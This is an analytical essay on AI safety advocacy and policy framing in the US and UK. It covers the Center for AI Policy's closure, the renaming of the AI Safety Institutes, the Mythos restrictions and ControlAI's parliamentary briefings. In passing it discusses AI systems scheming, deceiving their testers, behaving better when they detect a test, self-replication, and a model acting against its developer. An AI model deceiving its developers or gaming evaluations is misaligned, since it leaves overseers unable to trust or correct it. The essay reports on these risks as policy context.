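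The memo has to use very plain words. In April 2025 a district office director asked Green-Lowe for material to help explain what a data centre is. Two months earlier, Green-Lowe had met a House member who did not know that nobody can simply read a language model's reasoning off its internal workings. Congress had also made little use of specialised terms in its two recent non-binding reports on AI. According to Green-Lowe, the words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which supported the view that rigorous evidence for existential risk was lacking.

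### How much to say about yourself

The federal government was spending about half a billion dollars a year on AI research, and in 2023 it set aside $20 million for safety. Green-Lowe advised anyone asking for more safety funding to talk "mostly about interpretability and reliability, not microdooms and superintelligence explosions". Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and a reliable model works as intended even in unfamiliar conditions. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points averts 100 microdooms.

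This is mostly good advice, because an agency can judge a proposal to study a model's internal workings but can't check a claim about microdooms. The word "reliability" is riskier, because an agency could spend the whole grant on making AI better at reading X-rays, which would be worthwhile but would do little about a system that deceives its makers. An advocate who cares about deception should name it in the description of the research the grant will fund.

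A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, a potential donor to CAIP that pays for work on AI risk, told Green-Lowe that the group was already publicly conflating unreliable AI with AI that might deceive and kill everyone. The manager worried that CAIP would give up honesty for influence. Green-Lowe replied with three recent articles in which CAIP had openly stated its fear of existential risk.

He similarly accused some organisations, which seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risk from AI, of taking care to look like mainstream think tanks with a broad range of interests. He thought officials who believed this would have no special reason to call such a think tank in an AI emergency, since Washington has thousands of policy experts, many with better connections. If officials recognised the pretence, he expected them to conclude that the group was misrepresenting itself and was "not even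 particularly skilled at deception".

RAND's experience supports only half of this argument. RAND is about as mainstream as a think tank can be, and the White House accepted its help with Biden's executive order. But its funding from Open Philanthropy then gave Senator Cruz a reason to attack it. A group's general reputation can get it access to officials, but it can lose that access if they learn about its funder from the newspapers.

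Groups have decent reasons for discretion. Green-Lowe himself mentioned that they want to avoid attacks from politicians such as Cruz. After Politico's articles about effective altruists in Washington, a staffer could look up an organisation's donors and dismiss its evidence without reading it. Some think tanks work on many subjects and would mislead people by presenting themselves as AI safety campaigns. Their employees may also disagree about the risk of extinction.

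Green-Lowe also withheld names. He used labels such as "Person K" for the grantmakers he criticised, and he said that identifying the offices that took CAIP's edits would seriously breach Washington's norms. But his complaint was about groups that leave officials unsure whom they work for. A lobbyist who keeps a staffer's draft confidential is protecting someone else's business, and the staffer knows whom the lobbyist works for.

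### Counting researchers and advocates

To show that the movement neglected advocacy, Green-Lowe counted the people working on AI governance in the United States. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. He used the websites of organisations he knew, and some information from LinkedIn, to sort people by job title, counting a "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher and a "communications director" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did, and counted some people as half-time. He left out civil servants, most professors and students, and anyone working on technical alignment.

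Green-Lowe spent a few hours on the exercise and called some of his decisions snap judgments. He did not publish the list, but readers with a specific concern could email him under their real names, and those he didn't know had to join a video call first. Job titles are also a poor guide to what people do, since a policy analyst may brief Congress every week. Green-Lowe tried to allow for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as professional advocates. That gave him about 180 researchers to 65 advocates, or 2.8 to one.

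His choices about whom to include matter more. He left out CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the original ratio to about 3.1. He also left out researchers in Britain whose work applies to American policy. Three British groups employed 64 such researchers, and including them would raise the ratio to about 4.8. So researchers outnumbered advocates on any reasonable count, but the ratio could have ranged from just under three to nearly five.

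Green-Lowe used a comparison with building to argue that the movement had too many researchers, which the ratio alone does not show. One surveyor can save time for a thousand builders, but if only two people are building a house, neither should survey full-time. He ranked work on AI governance by how close it was to a change in the law, with officials first, then advocates, people who draft bills, people who comment on proposals, and finally theorists. He thought a field with fewer than 60 advocates could not make much use of theory.

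His own examples only partly support this. He placed an overview of catastrophic AI risks from the Center for AI Safety among the most distant work, because only about six of its 55 pages suggested what to do and he couldn't see how an advocate would use it. Yet Wasil had based his list of dangers on it. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues didn't contain a bill either, but the British government still took up its definition. People helped bring both papers into government, which is Green-Lowe's point, but those people needed research to draw on.

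### The case for research first

A reader of the series answered that there should be far more proposals than draft bills. The reader thought that a few policies probably do most of the good and that some that look promising turn out to be useless or harmful, so people should discard most ideas before anyone drafts them. The reader rated only four of the eleven orphans as clearly good. Green-Lowe agreed that the movement could propose five or ten times as many policies as it drafted, but he objected to its spending five or ten times as long on proposing them, since having an idea ought to take much less time than writing a law.

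Donors worried instead that advocacy could do damage. A research paper that fails usually wastes only the money, but a bad federal law may last for decades because Congress seldom repeals one. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote that people concerned about AI did not even agree on whether speeding up its development was good or bad. By 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe thought it was too late to be tentative. There were almost no federal rules on AI safety, so he expected nearly any sensible one to help. He estimated that even a popular bill introduced in May 2025 would not change companies' behaviour until about October 2027.

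Clumsy advocates might also turn AI safety into one party's cause. Green-Lowe thought that roughly four hours of training per person would prevent most of this, mainly by teaching people that, at work, they shouldn't compare AI to global warming or Covid. That seems optimistic, since training could not have kept these advocates out of Cruz's quarrel over "safety".

The policy writer Anton Leicht warned that a failed bill can make the whole case look weak, especially when it fails somewhere as friendly to regulation as California. Green-Lowe replied that people who predict a disaster and never propose a law look insincere. Later events in California supported Green-Lowe's view more than Leicht's, since the governor who vetoed SB 1047 signed SB 53 a year later. But SB 53 required much less of developers, so the defeat may still have set advocates back.

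Some donors also feared that a weak group would take up officials' time that could have gone to a better one. This is a serious problem if a staffer has only half an hour a year for an idea, as Green-Lowe estimated. The former CAIP researcher thought good meetings create more interest than they use up. Representative Bill Foster, for example, spent half an hour at an event where students demonstrated AI's dangers to congressional staff, and later went to other events on AI safety.

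These general arguments only partly explain why CAIP closed. It needed about $1.6 million a year, and in May 2025 it had $150,000. Open Philanthropy, which funded some advocacy, turned it down in a letter telling Green-Lowe that it admired the group's policy work but doubted its "political aptitudes". He objected that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks, and argued that grantmakers favoured research because so many of them had been researchers. The former colleague partly accepted that explanation but also blamed CAIP for hiring too fast, putting people in the wrong jobs and never agreeing on a direction. Two of the founding team had left early.

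Compulsory private audits were proposed again after the group closed. In *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the American Action Forum, a think tank, describes a 2026 draft House bill under which licensed outside auditors would review whether AI companies follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. There is no public evidence that the bill's drafters used CAIP's text.

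Green-Lowe argued for short documents in a series that, by his own count, ran to about 40,000 words. Reading it at an ordinary speed would take more than two and a half hours, at least five times as long as he thought a staffer could spend on one proposal in a year. But he was writing for donors and researchers, and the series persuaded at least one reader to give CAIP $10,000. His most specific requests came at the end of the seventh post. He wanted large donors to hire at least ten experienced political advocates and ten grantmakers from ordinary charities, and suggested that smaller donors pay an analyst about $50,000 to assess advocacy groups for them.

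## From "safety" to "security"

By the Center for AI Policy's last months, "safety" had become a suspect word in Washington. In February 2025 the American vice president mocked AI safety in front of foreign leaders, and three days later Britain removed the word from its AI institute's name. The United States did the same in June. Advocates had been calling AI a security problem since at least 2023, when Wasil told staffers about "global security risks". In 2025 governments adopted similar language, but they decided for themselves which dangers it covered.

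### Vance in Paris, Kyle in Munich

The Bletchley summit had been about AI safety. When a successor met in Paris in February 2025, the French hosts called it the AI Action Summit. J. D. Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

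Vance distrusted large companies that ask for safety rules, since rules can protect whoever already leads the market. He also promised to keep American AI free of ideological bias, and recalled an image generator that had shown George Washington as black. But he took security seriously. He said that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for spying and propaganda, and he promised to protect American models and chips "from theft and misuse". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) also quotes him as saying he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window".

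Like Cruz, some other Republicans believed that "AI safety" was a polite name for left-wing social policy. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, thinks they had some grounds, because the phrase sometimes did cover misinformation, diversity and climate change. Kraus also shows that the retreat from AI safety began before Trump returned to office. In late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. By the summer of 2025, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, had issued a statement on AI that didn't contain the word "safety".

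On 14 February, Britain's Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute, which had grown out of the 2023 taskforce, was now the AI Security Institute. The timing made the change look like a response to Vance, though Kyle didn't present it that way. He said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). Most of the dangers he described came from malicious people, such as state-backed hackers or the fraudsters who had impersonated bank officials on a video call and stolen $25 million.

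Towards the end, however, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". This was about as strong as the language a forum writer would use, though Kyle did not use the word "extinction". Kyle also used the term "AGI", which Guest had advised against in 2023 because it sounded like science fiction.

### What each institute lost and kept

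The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) named four subjects for the institute's first tests: abilities that could help criminals and terrorists; effects on society, including bias, discrimination and damage to democracy; the strength of models' safeguards; and loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people tried to intervene. The paper also stated that "Both AI safety and security are in scope."

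Only the second of the four subjects was dropped. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that announced the new name, UK government officials wrote that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Freedom of speech had not been one of the four subjects, so mentioning it was probably meant to reassure people who shared Vance's suspicions. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

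Kyle nevertheless said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". In a written statement to Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, Kyle (2025) said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on". That may fairly describe how the staff had spent their time, but it contradicts the 2023 plan.

The documents differed on whether loss of control was still on the list of risks. In Munich, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". The press release from the same day mentioned weapons, hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse, but not control. In the letter and the written statement ten days later, Kyle cited a warning from Yoshua Bengio's international report that risks might come "from the models themselves", but did not repeat that a loss of control would be catastrophic.

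The institute's work continued under the new name. In April 2025 it published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself without human help. In July it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that began with about £15 million. The fund's name used a term from the forums, although the institute had just dropped "safety" from its own name. The fund was aimed at researchers, who already knew what alignment meant. The AI Security Institute's official web page now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", without using either "safety" or "security".

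The American institute changed more. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed its goals under Biden as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice and supporting international coordination. The institute already had a security role, since Christiano's job there was to test models that raised national security concerns. In February 2025 the new administration was preparing to dismiss recently hired staff across the government. Axios reported that these included most of the institute's staff, because the institute was so new. A former Commerce Department official complained that the administration was "allergic" to the word "safety".

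On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) tells the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also tells it to assess rival countries' AI, including "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior", and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

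| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Old name | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| What stayed | Tests for help with weapons and hacking; safeguards; research on human control | A home at NIST; tests for national security risks |
| What went | Bias, discrimination and other effects on society | The stated goal of advancing the science of AI safety |
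| What was new | A criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office | Assessing rival countries' AI; opposing foreign regulation |

Lutnick's statement does not mention human oversight or loss of control. It mentions covert behaviour only in the passage about foreign models, although an American model could also hide what it was doing. But the words "such as" leave the list of risks open, so CAISI's staff could test American models for deception if they could show that the risk was "demonstrable". That was difficult in 2025 but became easier after the attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

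People in Washington disagreed about how much the change mattered. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed it as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025) saw a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and competitiveness, and wrote that in governing AI "language is never neutral". Lutnick's text supports Carvao's reading, since it adds a duty to oppose regulation abroad, which a change of name alone would not have required.

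Advocates had adopted the language of security partly because they thought Republicans would trust it. But Lutnick, a Republican cabinet secretary, also complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security".

### What advocates gain from the word

Every large government already employs thousands of people to protect national security, and they have money, legal powers and security clearances. Kyle could give the institute partners at once, including the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, without asking Parliament for a new law. Biden had likewise based his reporting rules on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. An advocate whose request can be met with existing powers like these may not need a legislator to sponsor a bill.

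A focus on security also gives a public institute work that companies can't easily do themselves. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because testers need very sensitive knowledge. For example, to find out whether a model would really help somebody build a chemical weapon, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and governments don't publish that.

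Politicians in both parties want to protect their country, and few want to explain a failure to voters. A $25 million theft is also easier to picture than an AI system with the wrong goal. Kyle could report results in Munich, including the finding that people could get around the safeguards of every model the institute had tested. Listeners could see why that mattered without having an opinion about superintelligence.

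Treating the work as security also leads officials to keep more of the results to themselves. Kyle promised that the institute would test models from every country, open or closed, but said that Britain "can't discuss these results publicly" and would share them with allies. Legislators and outside researchers therefore have to trust conclusions they cannot check. That is awkward for advocates whom critics already accuse of asserting dangers without evidence.

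### How talk of security becomes a race

According to a friend, one advocate tried to keep arms races and weapons out of his conversations with congressional staffers. He sometimes found that staffers who had heard other visitors describe AI in those terms were less worried about a catastrophe and more eager to "outcompete China". He preferred to talk about systems that nobody could control and about companies cutting corners to keep up with one another. One staffer still told him that the United States needed to innovate as much as possible and that safety should not get in the way.

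This is a second-hand report of a few meetings, but Wasil reached much the same conclusion in his later review, and a hypothetical example shows how an official might reason. Suppose that speeding up American AI would cut the chance that China builds a dangerous system first from 40% to 20%, but raise the chance that American developers lose control of theirs from 5% to 15%. An official who has heard only about China will want to speed up. If the official has heard about both risks, they have to weigh a 20-point drop in the first against a 10-point rise in the second. Speeding up is then a mistake if losing control would be more than twice as bad as China building a dangerous system first.

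The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would still choose to race. But a visitor who mentions only rival states leaves out the risk of losing control, which might change the answer.

Advocates can reply that some security policies slow the race. Tighter controls on chip exports may hold rivals back, and better protection for model weights makes it harder for rivals to catch up by stealing them. If the leading country is two years ahead, it can spend six months testing a model and still be in front. But that only helps if the country does the testing, and neither Vance in Paris nor Lutnick in June suggested that America should use its lead to go more slowly.

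### The safety engineers' complaint

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think the AI safety movement has damaged the much older discipline of safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety groups of "safety revisionism", meaning that they keep the engineers' terms but remove their meaning.

Their history begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought that engineers should calculate a risk and that the public, through its institutions, should decide whether to accept it. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the level of risk people accept in ordinary life. Once society has set such a limit, engineers can work out how reliable each part of a system has to be.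 A protective system in the strictest of four standard grades may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, while one in the loosest may fail up to once in ten.

The developer then writes a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific place. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies use the term for something much looser. One company's version would support the claim that its models will not "autonomously" try to undermine its safety measures, but it gives no failure rate and doesn't define "autonomously". A company may also test a model's general abilities without knowing whether its customer will use it to summarise emails or to choose targets, which an engineer would regard as different systems even if the model were identical.

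According to Khlaaf and Myers West, this makes it easier for armed forces to adopt AI that isn't ready. A defence official who sees the words "safety case" may assume that the model has passed the usual checks. An official who also believes that China will win unless America moves quickly has a reason not to check closely. Their example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate such models for military use. It tested general capabilities instead of following established safety practice, and the Pentagon then set up a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Khlaaf and Myers West think Britain's renamed institute takes a similar approach.

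They also offer an explanation for Vance's line about hand-wringing. The "reliable power plants" he wanted require safety engineering, but by 2025 many people associated "safety" with speculation about what a future AI might want. A politician could therefore dismiss "safety" without seeming to attack power plant inspections.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that the borrowed terms raise expectations that are not met. They are less convincing about who is to blame, because they lump companies that sell AI to armed forces together with groups that want to restrain those companies. CAIP's bill would have required developers to pass an outside audit before getting a permit, and it is hard to see how that would speed up military adoption. Vance also gave his own reasons for distrusting safety rules, which concerned large companies and political bias.

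Khlaaf and Myers West also treat the idea of a model acting on its own as mostly speculation. That position was easier to defend before the attack on Hugging Face. An engineer can measure how often a valve sticks because testing the valve doesn't change how it behaves. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, so the traditional method isn't enough by itself. They could fairly reply that nobody should put such a model in a weapon.

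Khlaaf and Myers West have more in common with some safety advocates than their tone suggests. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of Kyle's speech, warned that an institute concerned only with misuse would resemble an aviation regulator that checked the pilot and ignored the aircraft. "Security" usually implies an attacker, but a water system or an electricity grid can fail without one. Khlaaf and Myers West similarly write that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will lead to more national security failures.

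CAIP thought the British institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator". That was a reasonable reading of the press release, but Kyle's speech contradicts it. The description fits Lutnick's later statement much better. CAIP was relaxed about the name. It pointed out that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and said America could copy the British name as long as its institute kept working on harms both with and without a clear perpetrator. Four months later the American institute got a different name and a remit that left out harms without one.

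In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed that the British government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". Advocates who worried mainly about loss of control kept most of what they wanted from the renamed institute, but it no longer had a place for those who worried about discrimination.

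### Leicht on renaming without changing

Soon after the Paris summit, many advocates were discussing how to "speak Republican". In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht thought these advocates had misunderstood why they were losing. In 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI, so they were grateful to any expert who would explain it, and the expert could add a warning. By 2025 politicians believed they understood it, and they could also look up which side an expert had taken over California's SB 1047.

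The advocates had little else to bargain with. Voters told pollsters that they supported AI safety rules, but hardly any ranked the subject among their main concerns. Republicans associated the cause with Democrats, and Democrats showed little interest in defending it. Leicht also considered the "Secret Congress", a name sometimes used for bills that pass with votes from both parties because nobody is paying attention. Such bills need to be inexpensive and uncontroversial, and much of what advocates wanted was expensive and politically difficult.

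Leicht didn't think a new label could fix any of this. He imagined "Paulus, head of AI security" warning Congress about loss of control, and people noticing his resemblance to "Saulus, head of AI safety". Asked what the difference was, Paulus couldn't reply that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht would accept a new name for a new agenda, but he wanted advocates to decide first which of their 2023 proposals they would give up.

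CAIP's experience suggests that this is not enough either, since its concessions to Republicans never won its bill a powerful sponsor.

The renamed institutes provide a better reply. Leicht was writing about advocates trying to win votes, but a government office first has to survive. In February 2025 the American institute looked likely to lose most of its staff, but in 2026, as CAISI, it was reviewing new models from the largest companies. Nobody can prove that it would have closed if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute, and Lutnick changed its agenda as well as its name, as Leicht would have expected. But the office still existed in 2026, when officials wanted models tested.

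One reader of Leicht's essay proposed that advocates describe uncontrolled AI as a threat to the state itself, "a potential adversary in its own right". Campaigners who call superintelligence a national security threat do roughly this. The approach keeps loss of control within the security argument, but it could also encourage military leaders to ask for more powerful AI to fight the threat.

Another reader recalled the American scientists who campaigned against nuclear tests in the 1950s. Many had moral objections to the weapons, but they found that officials would listen only if they accepted nuclear deterrence. Their reliance on expertise then became a weakness, because Edward Teller and other equally qualified physicists disagreed with them in public. Working within the official vocabulary still achieved something, as the Limited Test Ban Treaty passed in 1963. The treaty banned tests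 in the air, under water and in space, but the arms race continued with tests underground.

### What Mythos changed

In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration began to reconsider. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos Preview, so good at exploiting software flaws that officials considered it a national security risk. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column by a writer who discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that the White House opposed the company's plan to widen access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials were also discussing a formal government review of new models before release, which would go well beyond the Biden reporting rules that Trump had revoked.

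Google, Microsoft and xAI then agreed to give the government early access to their models for review by CAISI. The National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. At the same time, the administration was trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. So some officials were working to remove Anthropic's models from the government while others tried to bring Mythos in.

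In June the administration went further and blocked Anthropic's newest models, which CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* identifies as Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. About two weeks later it let the company supply some "trusted" American firms, according to South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By 1 July it had lifted the restrictions, and ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) called the episode a "weekslong ban tied to cybersecurity concerns".

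The timing suggests that the new vocabulary didn't bring this about. People had been describing AI to American officials as a security threat for three years, and Lutnick had heard the argument often enough to have a view on who was abusing it. Advocates had no more persuasive phrase in early 2026, but the government's own experts now had a model they could run and whose results they could check. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) gives a timeline of the company's previous six months that starts with a 19,000-word essay of warning and ends with the White House shutdown. The essay hadn't led the White House to restrict anything.

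David Sacks, the White House adviser who had complained of a "doomer industrial complex", had also left that job, and Trump's own voters were growing angry about data centres. Nobody can tell from a single case how much each of these changes contributed. But Mythos is the explanation that best fits what the government did, because officials restricted models that were good at hacking and gave hacking as the reason.

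The vocabulary probably did affect how the government responded. Cybersecurity was the first item on Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks, so a model that was very good at hacking was clearly CAISI's business, and the National Security Agency already had people who could evaluate it. If Mythos had instead been unusually good at deceiving its developer, officials would have had no particular reason to look based on the list, and it is less clear which agency would have warned about it.

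Security powers also give the government of the day wide discretion. Platformer reports that some critics feared the administration would use a review to hold back models it considered "woke", or to extract favours from companies. Lutnick had himself accused his predecessors of censorship in the name of national security. A statute with published criteria, like those for permits in CAIP's bill, would give a company a basis for challenging a decision.

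Mythos had shown officials what a model could do for whoever controlled it, but not a model acting against its developer's wishes, which people on the forums had worried about longest. The attack on Hugging Face, which became public two weeks after the restrictions ended, came much closer to showing that.

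## Briefing lawmakers with the word "extinction"

Wasil put loss of control well down a list of dangers, and the Center for AI Policy left its preferred moratorium out of its bill. The campaign group ControlAI has been blunter. Its staff avoid jargon, but they ask British lawmakers to sign a statement that contains the word "extinction". The statement had 125 signatories by May 2026. Two people now central to ControlAI's work argued in 2023 that advocates who soften their message are lying.

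### Is leaving something out a lie?

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture described a line of reasoning they had heard from many people who worry about AI. These people think it would be best if everyone stopped trying to build AGI, but doubt that any government would agree. So they argue for something milder and keep quiet about their real view, for fear of losing credibility. Leahy and Alfour considered this lying, even when well-intentioned, whenever people hid their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things".

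They also thought it hurt anyone who spoke openly. People often told them that most of the AI safety community disagreed with them about stopping, which they blamed on colleagues who agreed with them in private. When advocates stay silent about a view because it sounds extreme, others are more likely to keep seeing it as extreme. Their main example was responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They wrote that many advocates loudly praised these policies while believing that a saner world would already have stopped and that carrying on meant "more than a 10% chance we all die".

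The most popular reply on the Effective Altruism Forum used the minimum wage as a comparison. It argued that someone who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't deny wanting $20. The comparison is good, but it depends on what the listener already knows. A legislator who hears a union ask for $15 will assume the union would happily take more, but an official who is new to AI and hears a specialist recommend a scaling policy may well assume the specialist thinks the policy is enough.

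A mild proposal alone doesn't show that its author secretly wants a stronger one, and some of the accused simply disagreed with Leahy and Alfour. The essay called Paul Christiano's silence the loudest of all. Christiano answered in the comments on the LessWrong copy that he had never hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. Another commenter believed that scaling policies required by a regulator could bring the risk below 5%.

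In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour defined a lie as anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker believes. By this definition, people can lie by accident, or while being as honest as they can. The definition doesn't work as a technical term because the first essay also accused people of cowardice and of "lying for personal gain", which are accusations about motive. One speaker in the dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* had once made much the same complaint as Leahy and Alfour, but felt their talk of lying and cowardice was "off". Moving to Washington had made this speaker more sympathetic to people who work with the government.

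LessWrong commenters argued about a Senate hearing where Gary Peters asked how worried the country should be about "apocalyptic" risks from AI, and how soon. According to one commenter, two witnesses more or less said that nobody needed to think about that yet. Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, then said he didn't know, and talked about how hard it is to forecast AGI. Some commenters thought he had dodged the question, while others thought Peters had mainly asked about timing. One suggested it would have been better to say that forecasting is very difficult but the catastrophic concerns are credible.

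That answer would have taken a few seconds longer and left the senators in much less doubt. I think advocates are entitled to choose which danger to raise first, as long as they give their real view to a legislator who asks how bad things could get. But a legislator who has heard only about bioweapons may never think to ask about anything else.

ControlAI did not always meet the essay's standard. In October 2023 it campaigned against responsible scaling policies and sent a truck around Parliament Square playing a clip of Christiano giving his odds of an AI takeover. The campaign's website listed no names at first, and later identified Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as its director. The group later campaigned against deepfakes. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), Alfour admits that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects to get its funding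 started. A commenter suspected that the group had cared about deepfakes mainly as a reason to slow AI down. Alfour defended the campaign's arguments on their merits, but if the commenter was right, ControlAI had been doing what its future leaders condemned.

### How a briefing works

Alfour then devised ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, which is to tell every relevant person in a democracy about the risk of extinction and ask each to act. Leticia García Martínez has carried out much of it in Britain. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff alone. Of the whole sample, 42% were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and 22% came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

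ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament, so García Martínez began by looking for members with an interest in AI. This was slow, but writing to strangers worked better than she expected. She followed up repeatedly with people who did not reply, and some thanked her for it. Meetings were meant to last 45 minutes, and she tried to end each one by asking whether a colleague might be interested.

She opens by reading out the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and handing over the list of signatories. If she said herself that AI could cause extinction, a member would ask how, and she would have to defend an outlandish claim as an unknown policy adviser. Members scan the list and sometimes remark that even Bill Gates is on it. She tells them that she was surprised too, and asks what could be worrying the people who build the technology. Some members suspect that the companies are exaggerating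 to attract investors. She replies that Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares. On loss of control, she can cite the government itself, using Kyle's Munich speech.

Next, García Martínez explains how companies make these systems, using as few technical terms as she can. Many members assume that if an AI system deceives someone, an engineer must have programmed it to, so she tells them that AI is "grown, not built". Developers feed data to a network that learns patterns from it, rather than writing its abilities line by line, and looking inside the network afterwards reveals little about how it works. She brings up what researchers call scheming only after explaining this. Because some people think a machine would have to be conscious or evil to scheme, she explains that it only needs to work out that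 its developer's intended strategy is not the best one for its own goals. She supports this with a study by Apollo Research, which has a video of under two minutes, and an article about the study in The Times.

The short phrases are for the member to use later. A member who signs a statement about extinction will have to explain why to colleagues and constituents, and, as García Martínez puts it, can't just say that some nice people made a compelling pitch. Civil servants had given similar advice to a reader of her first report, recommending that people explain things as if to a 12-year-old and make at most two points.

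She also compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before the public can use them. Anyone who rejects the comparison has to argue either that those standards are too strict or that AI is different. AI does differ in that nobody knows what a superintelligence would do, whereas a bridge engineer knows roughly how much traffic to expect, but that uncertainty is hardly a reason to hold AI's builders to a lower standard.

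Finally, she makes a specific request. An invented, very short version of such a briefing might run like this:

> In 2023 the heads of the biggest AI companies signed this statement, which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies grow AI systems from data rather than writing them line by line, and can't yet check what the systems have learned. Some systems have already deceived the people testing them. The same companies now want to build systems far more intelligent than we are. Would you add your name to the statement, and is there a colleague we should see?

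ControlAI's briefing raises the same worry as the 2022 forum post and mentions extinction in its first sentence. But it leaves out the 25% figure and the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A lawmaker who signed after hearing the briefing would know what ControlAI fears and who shares that fear, but would have learned much less than a reader of the post about why a deceptive machine might end up killing everyone.

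García Martínez gives the same message to every party. She had expected meetings with Conservative and Labour members to feel different, but party mattered less than a member's background, such as a degree in computer science, experience with environmental problems or a child who works in technology. She warns other advocates that parliamentarians will notice if a message changes with the audience.

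### What the supporters signed

When ControlAI showed its statement to several staffers and MPs, they all told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had signed. By February 2026 the statement had over 100 supporters. She admits she had sometimes believed the predictions that nobody would sign, and she now asks how many people discouraging advice has come from before she acts on it.

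The prediction was clearly wrong, but the statement is easier to sign than a summary might suggest. In its first sentence, prize-winning scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. A member who thinks the scientists are mistaken could still agree that they said it. García Martínez accurately writes that signatories "acknowledged the concern".

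The next part praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth, science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This is the only claim about superintelligence that signatories make in their own voice, and it does not mention extinction. Andrea Miotti (2026), summing up the campaign, described the British supporters as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Some may have signed mainly for that reason.

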